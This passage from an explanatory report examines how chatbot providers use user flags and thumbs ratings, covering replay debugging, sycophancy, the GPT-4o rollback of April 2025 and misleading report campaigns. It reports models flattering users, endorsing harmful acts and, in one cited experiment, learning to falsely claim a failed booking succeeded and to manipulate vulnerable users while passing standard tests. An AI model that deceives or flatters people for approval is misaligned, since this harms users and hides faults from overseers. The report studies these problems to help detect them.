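The true share is 40%. The small sample's estimate is closer, despite having about a ninth as many answers, because a larger share of the people in it replied. The estimate is still too low, and the range in the last row would be wider if it included sampling error. But the company can narrow that range by following up with the 76 people who didn't reply, which would be impractical with 3,900.

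The list of reasons also affects the answers. Cooper and Zafiroglu report that ChatGPT's 2023 form had checkboxes based on the idea that an AI should be "helpful, honest, and harmless", and they argue that such designs shape what users think their feedback is for. Someone annoyed by a forty-second wait would have had to call the answer unhelpful, and an analyst might then have looked for a fault in the text. To test for this, a company could give half its sample a blank box before the list and the other half only the list. If 30% of the written answers mention speed but only 5% of the people with just the list choose a similar reason, the list needs an entry for speed. Shuffling the entries would show whether people simply tick the first one.

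Some users can't give a reason even when they want to. In the interviews for *Feedback by Design*, one person said, "I know what I want, but I don't have the right adjectives." Another found it hard to describe what was wrong with a chart's layout. Users in this position tend to write comments like "improve the flow", which an engineer can't act on.

Sharma and colleagues built a chat program, FeedbackGPT, to make it easier for users to explain their feedback. Users could highlight a passage in red or green and attach a comment, or open a panel in which the model asked short questions until a vague reaction became a specific request. In a trial, 20 people each did one writing task with FeedbackGPT and another with ChatGPT, and they gave more and better feedback with FeedbackGPT. The trial tested all the features together, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them. The participants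 were also trying to improve their own drafts, which is a stronger motive for giving feedback than helping a company find a bug.

Highlighting looks especially suitable for flags, because a user can show where the problem is without naming it. Questions from a model are riskier, because a user who has no explanation may accept the first one offered. "Was the tone too cold?" could produce many complaints about tone, so it would be better to ask "What were you hoping for?" first.

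Anthropic already interviews users through a tool called Anthropic Interviewer, and may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude. A similar interview could follow a flag, preferably within minutes, before the user forgets the details. But even a willing and articulate user can usually describe only the symptom. People who found Claude Code forgetful in spring 2026 were right, but they could not have known that a bug was deleting the model's earlier reasoning.

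### Running the request again

Replay means sending a flagged request to the model again to see whether the fault recurs. One attempt proves little, because chatbots generate text partly at random and can answer differently each time.

Suppose a user flags a reply from a new version of a chatbot. A reviewer notices that the reply wrongly recommends antibiotics for a cold, and engineers run the same conversation 50 times on the new version and 50 times on the old one. The new version makes the mistake 12 times (24%) and the old one twice (4%). If the two versions were equally prone to the mistake, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one comparison in 100. The difference is probably real, although it could be anywhere from about 6 to 34 percentage points.

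An engineer who had tried the new version only once would have had a 76% chance of seeing a correct answer and might have closed the case. Even five attempts would have left a 25% chance of seeing no mistake. If a fault occurs only 1% of the time, an engineer needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

The 12 failures show that the new version is worse at this request, but not that it is worse in general. The engineers noticed the request because the new version had failed on it. Suppose each version mishandles 5% of requests, but not the same ones. Engineers who replayed requests flagged on the new version would then find many apparent regressions, and if they replayed requests flagged on the old version, they would find just as many apparent improvements. To compare the versions fairly, the company should replay a random sample of requests, or at least include flags from both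 versions.

Someone also has to define failure before the runs begin, which requires guessing why the user flagged the reply. Here, reviewers check whether each reply recommends antibiotics, preferably without knowing which version produced it. If the user had instead objected to a patronising tone, none of the 100 runs would measure that problem.

### Changing one component at a time

A new version of a chatbot usually changes more than the model. Suppose this one also has new instructions from the company and a new web search tool. To find out which change caused the problem, the engineers can put the old components back one at a time, then remove parts of the request, running each combination 50 times.

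| What the engineers run | Mistakes in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| New version, complete | 12 |
| New version with the old model | 11 |
| New version with the old search tool | 13 |
| New version with the old instructions | 2 |
| New version without the earlier conversation | 3 |
| Old version, complete | 2 |
| Old version with the new instructions | 11 |

A difference as small as 11 against 13 could easily be chance. The instructions clearly matter, and the last row confirms it, since adding them to the old version produces the mistake. But the mistake also nearly disappears when the engineers remove the earlier conversation. Perhaps the user had mentioned a doctor who always prescribes antibiotics, and the new instructions tell the chatbot to respect what users say about their own care. The mistake would then require both the instructions and the earlier conversation. An engineer who tested a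 fresh chat first might have blamed the long conversation and never looked at the instructions.

If the new model and the new instructions could each cause the mistake without the other, replacing only one would leave the fault in place. Engineers who tested them one at a time would wrongly rule out both, so they would have to replace them together. With three components there are only eight combinations of old and new, so they could test them all in 400 runs, at 50 runs each. With ten components there are 1,024 combinations, and they would have to choose which to test.

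### Faults that won't come back

Replay works only if the provider can recreate the conditions in which the model answered, which often takes more than the text of the conversation. The model may have used a memory of earlier chats that the user has since deleted. It may have read a web page that has changed, or a contract in Google Drive that Anthropic's feedback records leave out. If the provider has retired the old model version, it may have nothing to compare the new one with.

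Some problems depend on conditions outside the text of the conversation. OpenAI's engineers could trace Codex reports to the hardware that produced the answer, which matters if only certain machines are faulty. The Claude Code bug that deleted earlier reasoning affected sessions resumed after more than an hour, so an engineer who replayed every message without a break would not have triggered it.

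Agents are the hardest to replay because they change the things they work on. Once an agent has edited 30 files, a replay would start from the edited versions. The provider needs a copy of the files as they were before the agent started, and it needs to run the replay in isolation, particularly if the complaint is that the agent deleted something. It can also save the result of every search and command from the original session and feed these back to the model during the replay. That keeps conditions the same while the model repeats its original steps, but if the model runs a different search, there is no saved result to return. If the search tool was itself at fault, the replay will reproduce the tool's output without showing why it went wrong.

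Sometimes the provider never had the material, as when a Claude Code user rates a session but doesn't share the transcript. Organisations that block nonessential traffic can record the ratings on their own systems, but according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code still doesn't ask their users to share transcripts. Such an organisation could see its developers' ratings fall for a month while Anthropic receives no sessions to replay.

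When a flagged request produces no failures in 50 runs, the fault could still occur up to about 6% of the time under the conditions the engineers recreated. If those conditions lacked the user's memory or files, the runs provide almost no evidence of how often the fault occurs with them included.

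## Harms that users approve of or cannot see

Engineers can group and replay only the conversations that somebody flags. Some serious harms go unflagged because users don't notice anything wrong, and others because users like the answer. People give a thumbs-up to flattery they enjoy, so a model that flatters more can look like a better model.

### Harms without a complaint

Beginners often can't detect the errors that matter most to them. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students with little machine learning experience to repair two programs, each with four planted errors. The students used a chatbot that went along with their mistaken ideas for one program and a chatbot that corrected them for the other. With the agreeable chatbot, they kept more of their misconceptions, spent more time on bad advice and did significantly worse. Yet they rated the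 two chatbots equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference.

Other harms appear only after the user has had a chance to rate the answer. Sharma, McCain and colleagues' study of Claude conversations describes about 50 cases in which people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, mostly to partners, former partners and relatives. Many soon regretted it and felt that the words weren't really theirs. Some had damaged the relationship or were blocked. A thumbs-up given before the user sends such a draft reflects only how well it reads.

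The harm may also fall on somebody outside the conversation, who cannot flag the response. The Decoder describes a test question in which someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable". The most popular human reply on Reddit explained that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. The example comes from a study of 11 models by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They also had people read an AI's opinion of a conflict and then write to the other person involved. Of those whose AI had criticised their behaviour, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose AI had taken their side.

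A user can be completely satisfied with a reply that helps them do harm. In another of the study's test cases, the user considers copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work and submitting it. Across thousands of statements about deception, illegality and other harmful acts, an average of 47% of the replies that took a clear position endorsed the action. A user who wants help with a forgery is more likely to flag a refusal than a helpful reply, and Liu, Zhang and Choi found users praising answers to harmful requests.

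Finally, some people value a chatbot more as they become dependent on it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found a group of conversations in which users consulted Claude on almost every decision, including whether to shower or eat first. These users worried about message limits and losing their conversations. They would probably be quicker to complain about a service interruption than about an answer that made them more reliant on Claude.

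Researchers found all of these cases through experiments, prepared test questions and software that analyzed conversations. None came from a user flag, with or without an explanation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user approval misleading a provider involved GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users. OpenAI had prepared an update meant, among other things, to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of its changes added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used to score the model's answers during training.

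Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no test used in launch decisions tracked it. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the favourable results and released the update.

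The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model went beyond flattering users to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". By Sunday, staff could see from early usage and user feedback that it was not behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions late that night to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

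In its first statement, copied to its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". Its longer account on 2 May was more cautious, giving an "early assessment" that each of the changes "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had likely amplified the shift. Memory had made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. The account gives no results for a version trained without the thumbs signal, so it doesn't show how much of the problem came from ratings.

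User feedback probably contributed to the sycophancy during training and made the update look successful in the A/B tests, but after the launch it helped expose the problem. OpenAI doesn't separate bare flags from written complaints. The written complaints would have been much easier to interpret, because users disagreed about whether the behaviour was a fault. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what people posted about ChatGPT's sycophancy. Some complained that ChatGPT's feedback was meaningless if it would validate any position, while others welcomed the support. In a count of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the two groups would partly cancel out.

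A hypothetical A/B test shows how flattery can raise a model's thumbs-up rate and lower its thumbs-down rate. Suppose the candidate model flatters users twice as often as the current one. Users give a thumbs-up to 2% of flattering answers and 1% of other answers, and a thumbs-down to 0.2% of flattering answers and 0.5% of other answers.

| | Current model | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 100,000 | 100,000 |
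| Flattering answers | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 1,100 | 1,200 |
| Thumbs-down | 470 | 440 |
| Approval rate | 70% | 73% |

The candidate gets more praise and fewer complaints because it has more of the fault.

### What people approved of in Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in the rated conversations they had used to study changes over time. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher approval rate than rated conversations overall, whether the potential was for distorting beliefs, value judgments or actions.

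The researchers also looked at conversations with signs that the harm had already happened. Approval was again above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but substantially below average when they had adopted judgments that weren't their own or acted against their values. The researchers attribute the low approval to the regret that these users often expressed.

The contrast may come partly from how the software recognised these cases. It had to find evidence in the text of the conversation. Evidence of a false belief was often an expression of gratitude, such as a user thanking Claude for opening their eyes, while evidence that someone had acted against their values was often an expression of remorse. If a user sent a message scripted by Claude and never regretted it, the software might not have counted that as harm. High approval in the first group and low approval in the second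 are therefore unsurprising. The above-average approval for conversations with disempowerment potential is more informative, because the software could identify that potential without any sign of gratitude or regret.

That result is also limited because the ratings come only from people who chose to rate, and each applies to a whole conversation. Someone might spend sixty messages having a delusion confirmed and then press thumbs-up because Claude wrote a good letter at the end. Long conversations may also overrepresent satisfied users, since anyone put off by the flattery could leave after the first few replies. But the same pattern appeared in every topic, so a preference for certain subjects is unlikely to explain it.

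The study also had no comparison answers, so it can't show whether the same people would have rated a more candid reply even higher. The researchers conclude only that if users had found disempowerment potential obvious and unpleasant, it should have lowered their approval.

### Do people rate sycophantic answers higher?

Experiments can supply the missing comparison, because the researchers choose which answers people see. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two, people imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. One version of the chatbot was sycophantic and endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

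Participants rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. In the live chats, the sycophantic version left people 25% more convinced they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. But the study compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral reply, so it doesn't show that people want more flattery than they already get.

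In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Three had instructions to be "objective", mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and the fourth was an ordinary chatbot with no special instructions. Two hundred people each talked to one version about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. The objective version ended up with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%. But participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others.

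In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions about things like investing money and sharing it with a stranger. Before some decisions, participants talked to an ordinary chatbot or to one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants slightly preferred the ordinary chatbot.

| Task | Comparison | Difference in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Personal conflicts | Endorsing replies against disapproving ones | Quality 9% to 15% higher |
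| Policy discussions | Ordinary chatbot against the objective one | Satisfaction 0.64 points higher and trust 0.52 higher, on five-point scales |
| Policy discussions | Sycophantic chatbots against the ordinary one | No significant difference |
| Economic decisions | More sycophantic chatbot against the ordinary one | Usefulness 0.07 points lower and enjoyment 0.03 lower |

These results are consistent if approval rises as a chatbot becomes less critical, but levels off or dips once it is about as agreeable as current products. A company that made its model more sycophantic might then see little change in user ratings. Making the model less sycophantic could lower the ratings, so that the improvement looked like a regression.

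This pattern is only tentative. Naveed and Fain couldn't separate dislike of disagreement from dislike of the objective version's manner. People may also want more reassurance about a quarrel with their partner than about an investment. Preferences also vary from person to person. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. That is well above the third expected by chance, but nearly half chose one of the others. Those who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

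These studies surveyed participants after their conversations and did not measure thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The results therefore show what people prefer, but not whether they would press a button to express that preference.

Approval of a sycophantic answer doesn't prove that the answer did harm, either. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's initial inclination than against it, but talking to it still brought the decisions of people with opposite inclinations 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Participants apparently learned something despite the slant. Compared with having no chatbot, the more sycophantic version brought people's decisions neither closer together nor further apart.

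### Training a model on approval

If people approve of some harmful answers, a model trained on their approval may learn to give more of those answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this before the GPT-4o episode. They had a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talk to users simulated by other language models. The simulated users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the model on those ratings, then repeated the process.

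In one setting, the model tried to book tickets using a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the failure. Over several rounds of training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A real user might give a thumbs-up and not discover the lie until they got to the airport.

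In another setting, users described urges such as taking drugs or stealing. When only 2% of the users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Such a change would barely show in an average over all users. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into training improved test scores but did little to reduce the behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

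The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how likely it is in a real product. The researchers described the vulnerable users in ways that suggested they were gullible or overdependent, which made them easier to recognise than real vulnerable users would be. They also acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic.

The GPT-4o episode later provided a real, if less clear-cut, example of training on thumbs. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, then worked out when such training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. In their idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by a weight that grows with its reward. Let p be the share of answers that agreed with the false belief before training, and let w be the average weight of those answers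 divided by the average weight of the others. After training, the share is

new share = (p × w) ÷ (p × w + 1 − p)

If a model agreed with a false belief 30% of the time and w is 2, it will agree 46% of the time after training. Stronger training on the same rewards could raise w to 4 and the share to 63%. Any w above 1 increases sycophancy, but if the model initially agreed only 1% of the time, a w of 2 raises that to just 2%. The increase is therefore largest where the model already agrees with the user in some responses and corrects them in others.

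In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models, which are trained to predict what people prefer, often scored agreement with a false belief above a correction. The difference in scores predicted whether sycophancy would rise. They derived their formula from people's choices between two answers, but it applies to any reward, including one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They also derive a penalty for agreement that would stop sycophancy from increasing while changing the training as little as possible. To apply it, a company would need to reliably detect when an answer endorses something false.

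Companies can also combine approval with other goals. Sharma, McCain and colleagues tested a preference model (a reward model of this kind) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, then used the preference model to select among them. The selected answers were about as likely to be disempowering as answers picked at random. The preference model therefore didn't favour disempowering replies, as users' thumbs ratings did, but it didn't reduce them either. This is limited evidence about deployed models, because the prompts were artificial and the software that labelled the answers was noisy.

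There is little sign that competition for approval is making models steadily more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's inclination than against it, but the imbalance had shown no significant trend since 2024.

### Finding these harms without complaints

A random audit can catch errors that users miss if the reviewers know the subject. Finding flattery, dependence or rare misuse takes larger samples or methods designed to detect them.

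Classifiers can grade conversations whether or not anyone rated them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues used a small model to screen out irrelevant conversations and a larger model to grade the rest. At the rate they found, 76,000 out of 100 million daily conversations would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

Slightly more than 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs never reached the larger model because the screening step missed them. The classifiers also made false detections. For example, the results of a search for people who treated Claude as their master included people who made Claude call them "Master".

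A more basic limitation is that the software read each conversation separately, so someone who asks Claude for permission once a day, in a new chat each time, may never look dependent. The software also had no record of what users did afterwards unless they mentioned it. It found signs in 0.048% of conversations that users had adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% that they had acted against their own values, but the researchers think these figures are probably lower bounds. A classifier can recognise a factual error only if it is more accurate than the chatbot on that point, so a company's own model may be poor at checking its own output.

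**Targeted evaluations** put prepared questions to a model, ideally before launch. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and would treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release. One useful test, which Naveed and Fain took from earlier research, needs no user ratings. It presents the same conflict twice, once from each person's point of view. A model that tells both people they did nothing wrong is probably siding with whoever is asking. The ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini did this in 25% of 1,591 conflicts, and the strongly sycophantic version did it in 63%.

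Evaluations miss whatever their designers didn't think to measure. The mildly and strongly sycophantic versions both validated users in 94% of answers, so a test of validation alone would not have distinguished them, but on the two-sided conflicts the mild version sided with both people only 41% of the time. Many tests are also short, whereas Claude's validation of false beliefs tended to escalate over a conversation. A test with typical users would probably miss a model that manipulated only the vulnerable 2%.

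**Delayed surveys** can reveal consequences that appear after the conversation. A company could ask a random sample of users a month later whether they followed the chatbot's advice and what happened. Questions about events would work better than questions about satisfaction, because someone who wrongly believes they no longer need a medicine may be pleased with the advice but can still report that they stopped taking it. To find out whether the model contributed, the company could send the same questions to both groups in an A/B test. Sharma, McCain and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found clear long-term benefits for well-being, a result that ratings of individual answers couldn't have provided.

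Surveys still miss people who have stopped using the product or don't reply, and those people may have suffered the most. Surveys also rely on memory, and a user may not connect a failed friendship with advice from several weeks earlier. They are slow, too. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, so a survey a month later could have helped measure the damage but would have come too late to limit it.

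**Reports from third parties** can reveal harms that the user doesn't recognise. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for language models designed around users' well-being, describes family members who read a relative's conversations with a chatbot. They saw that the relative had taken ordinary supportive language as confirmation of an increasingly detached view of reality. A report like this comes with an explanation and perhaps the transcript.

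But relatives usually notice only severe cases, and those who live apart from the user may notice nothing. Relatives' reports can't show how common a problem is, and relatives may blame the chatbot for a crisis that had already begun. The provider may also be unable to find the conversation or discuss it without the user's consent. Other victims, such as a neighbour falsely accused in a letter, may not know that a chatbot was involved.

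## Flags on good answers, and flags meant to mislead

Users also flag good answers, such as a correct reply about antibiotics that disappoints someone hoping for a prescription. An engineer who treats such a flag as evidence of a fault could make the chatbot worse. Some people knowingly flag good answers to get content removed or to change what a model says.

### How many flags land on good answers

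No provider appears to have published what share of its chatbot's flags mark real faults rather than answers that were as intended. The closest figures come from other products and other kinds of feedback.

| Why a user might flag a good answer | Nearest published share | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct but unwelcome | 22% of disliked comments (*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*) | Bare dislikes, with reasons inferred by a model |
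| Proper refusal | None found | |
| Personal taste | About half of complaints (Don-Yehiya and colleagues) | Complaints typed in chats |
| Limit of the product | 6% of disliked comments, about text garbled by file conversion (*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*) | Bare dislikes, with reasons inferred by a model |
| Accidental click | None found | |

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* used a model to sort 283 disliked comments from an AI reviewer of research papers. The model judged 63 of them correct and substantive, and another 49 correct but trivial. The share of dislikes that fell on good comments is therefore 22% if triviality counts as a fault and 40% if it doesn't. People agreed with the model on 23 of the 26 labels they checked. However, a single uploaded paper drew 41 of the dislikes, so one annoyed author could have shifted these percentages noticeably.

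*BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports older figures for a whole product, Meta's chatbot of the same name. Crowdworkers disagreed with 21% of users' dislikes and 30% of their likes. The dislikes were explained reports, since a menu asked users why they disliked an answer. The crowdworkers may have misjudged some answers because they didn't know what the user had wanted.

Developers' written replies to AI code reviewers show that they sometimes reject reasonable comments. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that developers rejected 56.3% of the reviews from a tool called CodeRabbit. When they rejected comments about maintainability, the reason was more often a conflict with the team's own practices (31.6%) than a mistake by the tool (25.1%). *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) found that developers most often declined suggestions because they had designed the code that way on purpose.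 If the developers had flagged these comments without explanation, the flags would have looked the same as complaints about errors.

Some users want more than a product offers. Ai2 Scholar QA, which uses the scientific literature to answer questions, writes about 2,400 words per answer. Yet the most common request in 383 neutral or negative written comments was for more detail, according to *Ai2 Scholar QA* (2025). Longer answers might please those users but annoy others.

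### Refusals and slips of the finger

A proper refusal can disappoint people as much as a needless one. In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), direct refusals drew the most negative reactions. How the chatbot responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found a reply, while the user's intent explained 0.04%. If thumbs ratings follow the same pattern, a thumbs-down on a refusal is very weak evidence that the chatbot should have complied.

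A company can change the number of complaints by rewording its refusals, even if it refuses the same requests. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with infrequent refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. People who received the explained refusals were still slightly less satisfied overall than people who received no refusals.

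Implicit feedback has the same problem. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared nearly identical requests that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. For about half of the models he could measure precisely, refusals cut the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. One model's refusals seemed to make people continue, but they were retrying the request. Refusals may still be a minority of what users object to, since Liu and colleagues found more feedback on unsatisfactory answers than on refusals.

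How often users flag answers by accident depends on the size and position of the buttons. *Tappy* (2024), a tool that predicts how accurately people tap parts of a web page, predicted that users would hit one small icon on Yahoo! JAPAN 82% of the time, and at least 95% of the time if it were 3 mm larger. Even a much lower error rate could matter for a chatbot, because real complaints are rare. Suppose users try to tap "copy" 50,000 times a week and hit thumbs-down instead 1% of the time. That would add 500 accidental flags to the 700 real ones in the earlier example of citations and refusals.

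Advertisers identify accidental clicks by what people do next. *Unbiased Filtering Of Accidental Clicks in Verizon Media Native Advertising* (2023) counts a click as accidental if the user leaves the advertiser's page within a set time, such as three seconds. *You Must Have Clicked on this Ad by Mistake!* (2018) estimates the cutoff from how long people stay on the page. A chatbot provider could discount a thumbs-down if the user withdraws it or presses "copy" within a few seconds, though this would miss users who don't notice their mistake.

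### How likely a flag is to mark a fault

Even if users are good at telling faulty answers from good ones, most of their flags can land on good answers when faults are rare. Bayes' rule gives the share of flags that mark a real fault:

P(fault | flag) = P(flag | fault) × P(fault) ÷ P(flag)

P(flag) includes flags on both faulty and good answers. Suppose users flag 3% of faulty answers and 0.1% of good ones. For 100,000 answers, these rates give the following results:

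| Faulty answers | Flags on faulty answers | Flags on good answers | Share of flags that mark a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 90 | 77% |
| 1% | 30 | 99 | 23% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 100 | 3% |

Users judge answers equally well in every row, but a smaller share of their flags is confirmed as the chatbot improves. Staff who saw that share fall from 77% to 23% might wrongly conclude that users had become unreasonable. For the same reason, the 79% agreement with BlenderBot 3's dislikes is a poor guide to a modern chatbot that makes fewer mistakes. Flags can still be useful in the bottom row, where a flagged answer is about 29 times as likely to be faulty as one picked at random.

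A low share of confirmed flags doesn't show bad faith either. Etienne and Çelebi (2023), in *Listen to What They Say*, reviewed 8,975 posts that Facebook and Instagram users had reported as false news. These reports were explained, since users had chosen that category. Fact-checkers had confirmed only 7% of the posts as false. About 34% were probably irrelevant, including opinions and selfies that the reporter may simply have disliked. Most of the others contained a questionable claim or seemed to belong in another category, such as spam.

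### Learning whose flags to trust

If reviewers check some of the flags, the provider can learn which users' flags tend to be right. For each user, it starts with a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each value is for the chance that the user's next flag marks a real fault. The distribution has two parameters, α and β, and an average of α ÷ (α + β). After reviewers confirm s of the user's flags and reject r, the update is

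Beta(α, β) → Beta(α + s, β + r)

new average = (α + s) ÷ (α + β + s + r)

The starting parameters work like imaginary past flags, so beginning with Beta(2, 2) is like assuming reviewers have already confirmed two flags and rejected two.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags confirmed | 18 | 1 |
| Flags rejected | 2 | 0 |
| Share confirmed | 90% | 100% |
| Updated distribution | Beta(20, 4) | Beta(3, 2) |
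| Average | 83% | 60% |
| 95% range | 66% to 95% | 19% to 93% |

User B has a perfect record, but one flag is weak evidence, so the provider gives more weight to User A's flags. It can use the averages to decide which flags reviewers read first, or add them up to estimate how many real faults a batch contains. In practice, it should choose starting parameters that match the share of flags confirmed across all users, which may be far from half.

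These records also depend on what people ask about. Suppose two users are equally good at telling faulty answers from sound ones, but one asks about a topic where 10% of answers are faulty and the other about a topic where 1% are. The first could have 77% of their flags confirmed and the second only 23%. The provider should therefore compare users who ask about similar topics.

The method comes from work on false news. *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues, 2017) presents Detective, an algorithm designed after Facebook introduced a tool for flagging false stories. Some spam filters already gave reliable reporters more weight, but they assumed that the system knew who was reliable. Detective learns this by having experts check a few stories each round. It uses the results to estimate each user's chance of flagging a false story and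 of leaving a true one alone. It then estimates whether a story is false based on which users flagged it and which saw it but didn't flag it.

Detective draws a value at random from each user's distribution instead of using the average, so people with short records sometimes get a high weight and experts check what they flagged. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that this kind of exploration is necessary. In their example, one user is slightly better than a coin toss, and another is either always right or always wrong. An algorithm that uses only its best estimates can follow the first user forever, even if the second is always right.

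The Detective algorithm learns how accurate each user's flags are, so it can treat a flag from someone who is usually wrong as evidence that the story is true. It was tested with simulated flags on a real network of 4,039 Facebook users. In each of 100 rounds, 25 users posted stories, about a fifth of them false, and experts checked five. Some simulated users were right 90% of the time, some were right 10% of the time, and some guessed. Detective protected nearly as many people from false news as an ideal system that was given the list of false stories. In another test, it remained effective even when most users were hostile, while an algorithm that gave everyone's flags equal weight got worse.

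Real saboteurs would be harder to handle, because they could flag honestly until the system rated them reliable. The simulated experts also never made mistakes. A provider rarely has flags from several users to combine for the same chatbot answer. It would also have to review answers that a user did not flag to learn how many faults that user misses.

### When the reviewers miss the harm

A user's record measures how often reviewers agree with their flags, and reviewers can be wrong. Suppose someone flags ten answers that stereotype people from their region, and reviewers who don't recognise the stereotype reject all ten. Starting from Beta(2, 2), the estimated chance that reviewers will accept the user's next flag falls to 14%. The provider may then ignore the eleventh flag, which would shut the user out for recognising a harm that the reviewers missed.

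Users and experts sometimes judge answers differently. *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI writing tutor in a university English course. Students could like or dislike its comments and optionally explain a dislike. Experienced teachers rated the disliked comments 3.83 out of 5 on average, and the liked ones 4.12. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 45 dislikes, the study could have missed a real one. Coyne and colleagues conclude that teachers and students were judging different things. If a provider used teachers as reviewers, a student who disliked a correct but confusing comment might get a bad record.

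The provider can set aside some reviews for flags from users with poor or short records, as Detective does through its random draws. This helps if the provider has misjudged the user, but not if reviewers will reject the user's next flag for the same reason as the earlier ones. In that case, the provider needs to send some rejected flags to different reviewers, including people who know the language or community concerned. It should also update users' records when reviewers change their minds. Etienne and Çelebi saw significant changes in fact-checkers' ratings as late as nine months after collecting their data.

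Another reply is to use these records only for questions with checkable answers. Separating factual errors from personal wishes, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues did, would keep a user's taste from lowering the weight given to their factual complaints. But harms such as stereotyping fit neither group well.

The provider can also look for patterns among rejected flags. If 40 unrelated users flag similar answers and reviewers reject every flag, either the users share a misconception or the reviewers are missing the same problem. A single reliability score would hide this pattern. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of training on human ratings, notes that raters differ in their values as well as their expertise and attention. Someone with unusual values could therefore get the same low score as someone who clicks carelessly. Users' records are a good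 enough reason to review some flags before others, but not to discard flags from people with low scores.

### Telling a campaign from a real fault

On social networks, people have organised false reports to silence others. The Los Angeles Times (2021) described a program that sent surges of reports to TikTok's moderators to get videos removed and their creators banned. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Reporting for Duty* examined a network that encouraged its followers to report accounts critical of Islam or the Pakistani government. Facebook attributed the network to individuals in Pakistan and suspended 453 Facebook accounts and 107 Instagram accounts in August 2020. AlgorithmWatch's *The Insta-mafia* describes people who organise false reports for profit. In these campaigns, people falsely reported rule violations, so asking for a reason doesn't prevent abuse.

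Chatbots are a less obvious target for misleading flags because most answers are private and have no human author to ban. A campaign might try to make a model look worse than a competitor's, or to change how it answers political questions. No chatbot provider appears to have published a confirmed case of this. But a few votes can matter when models are close in quality. MIT's *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026) reports that removing a tiny fraction of users' votes can change which model ranks first.

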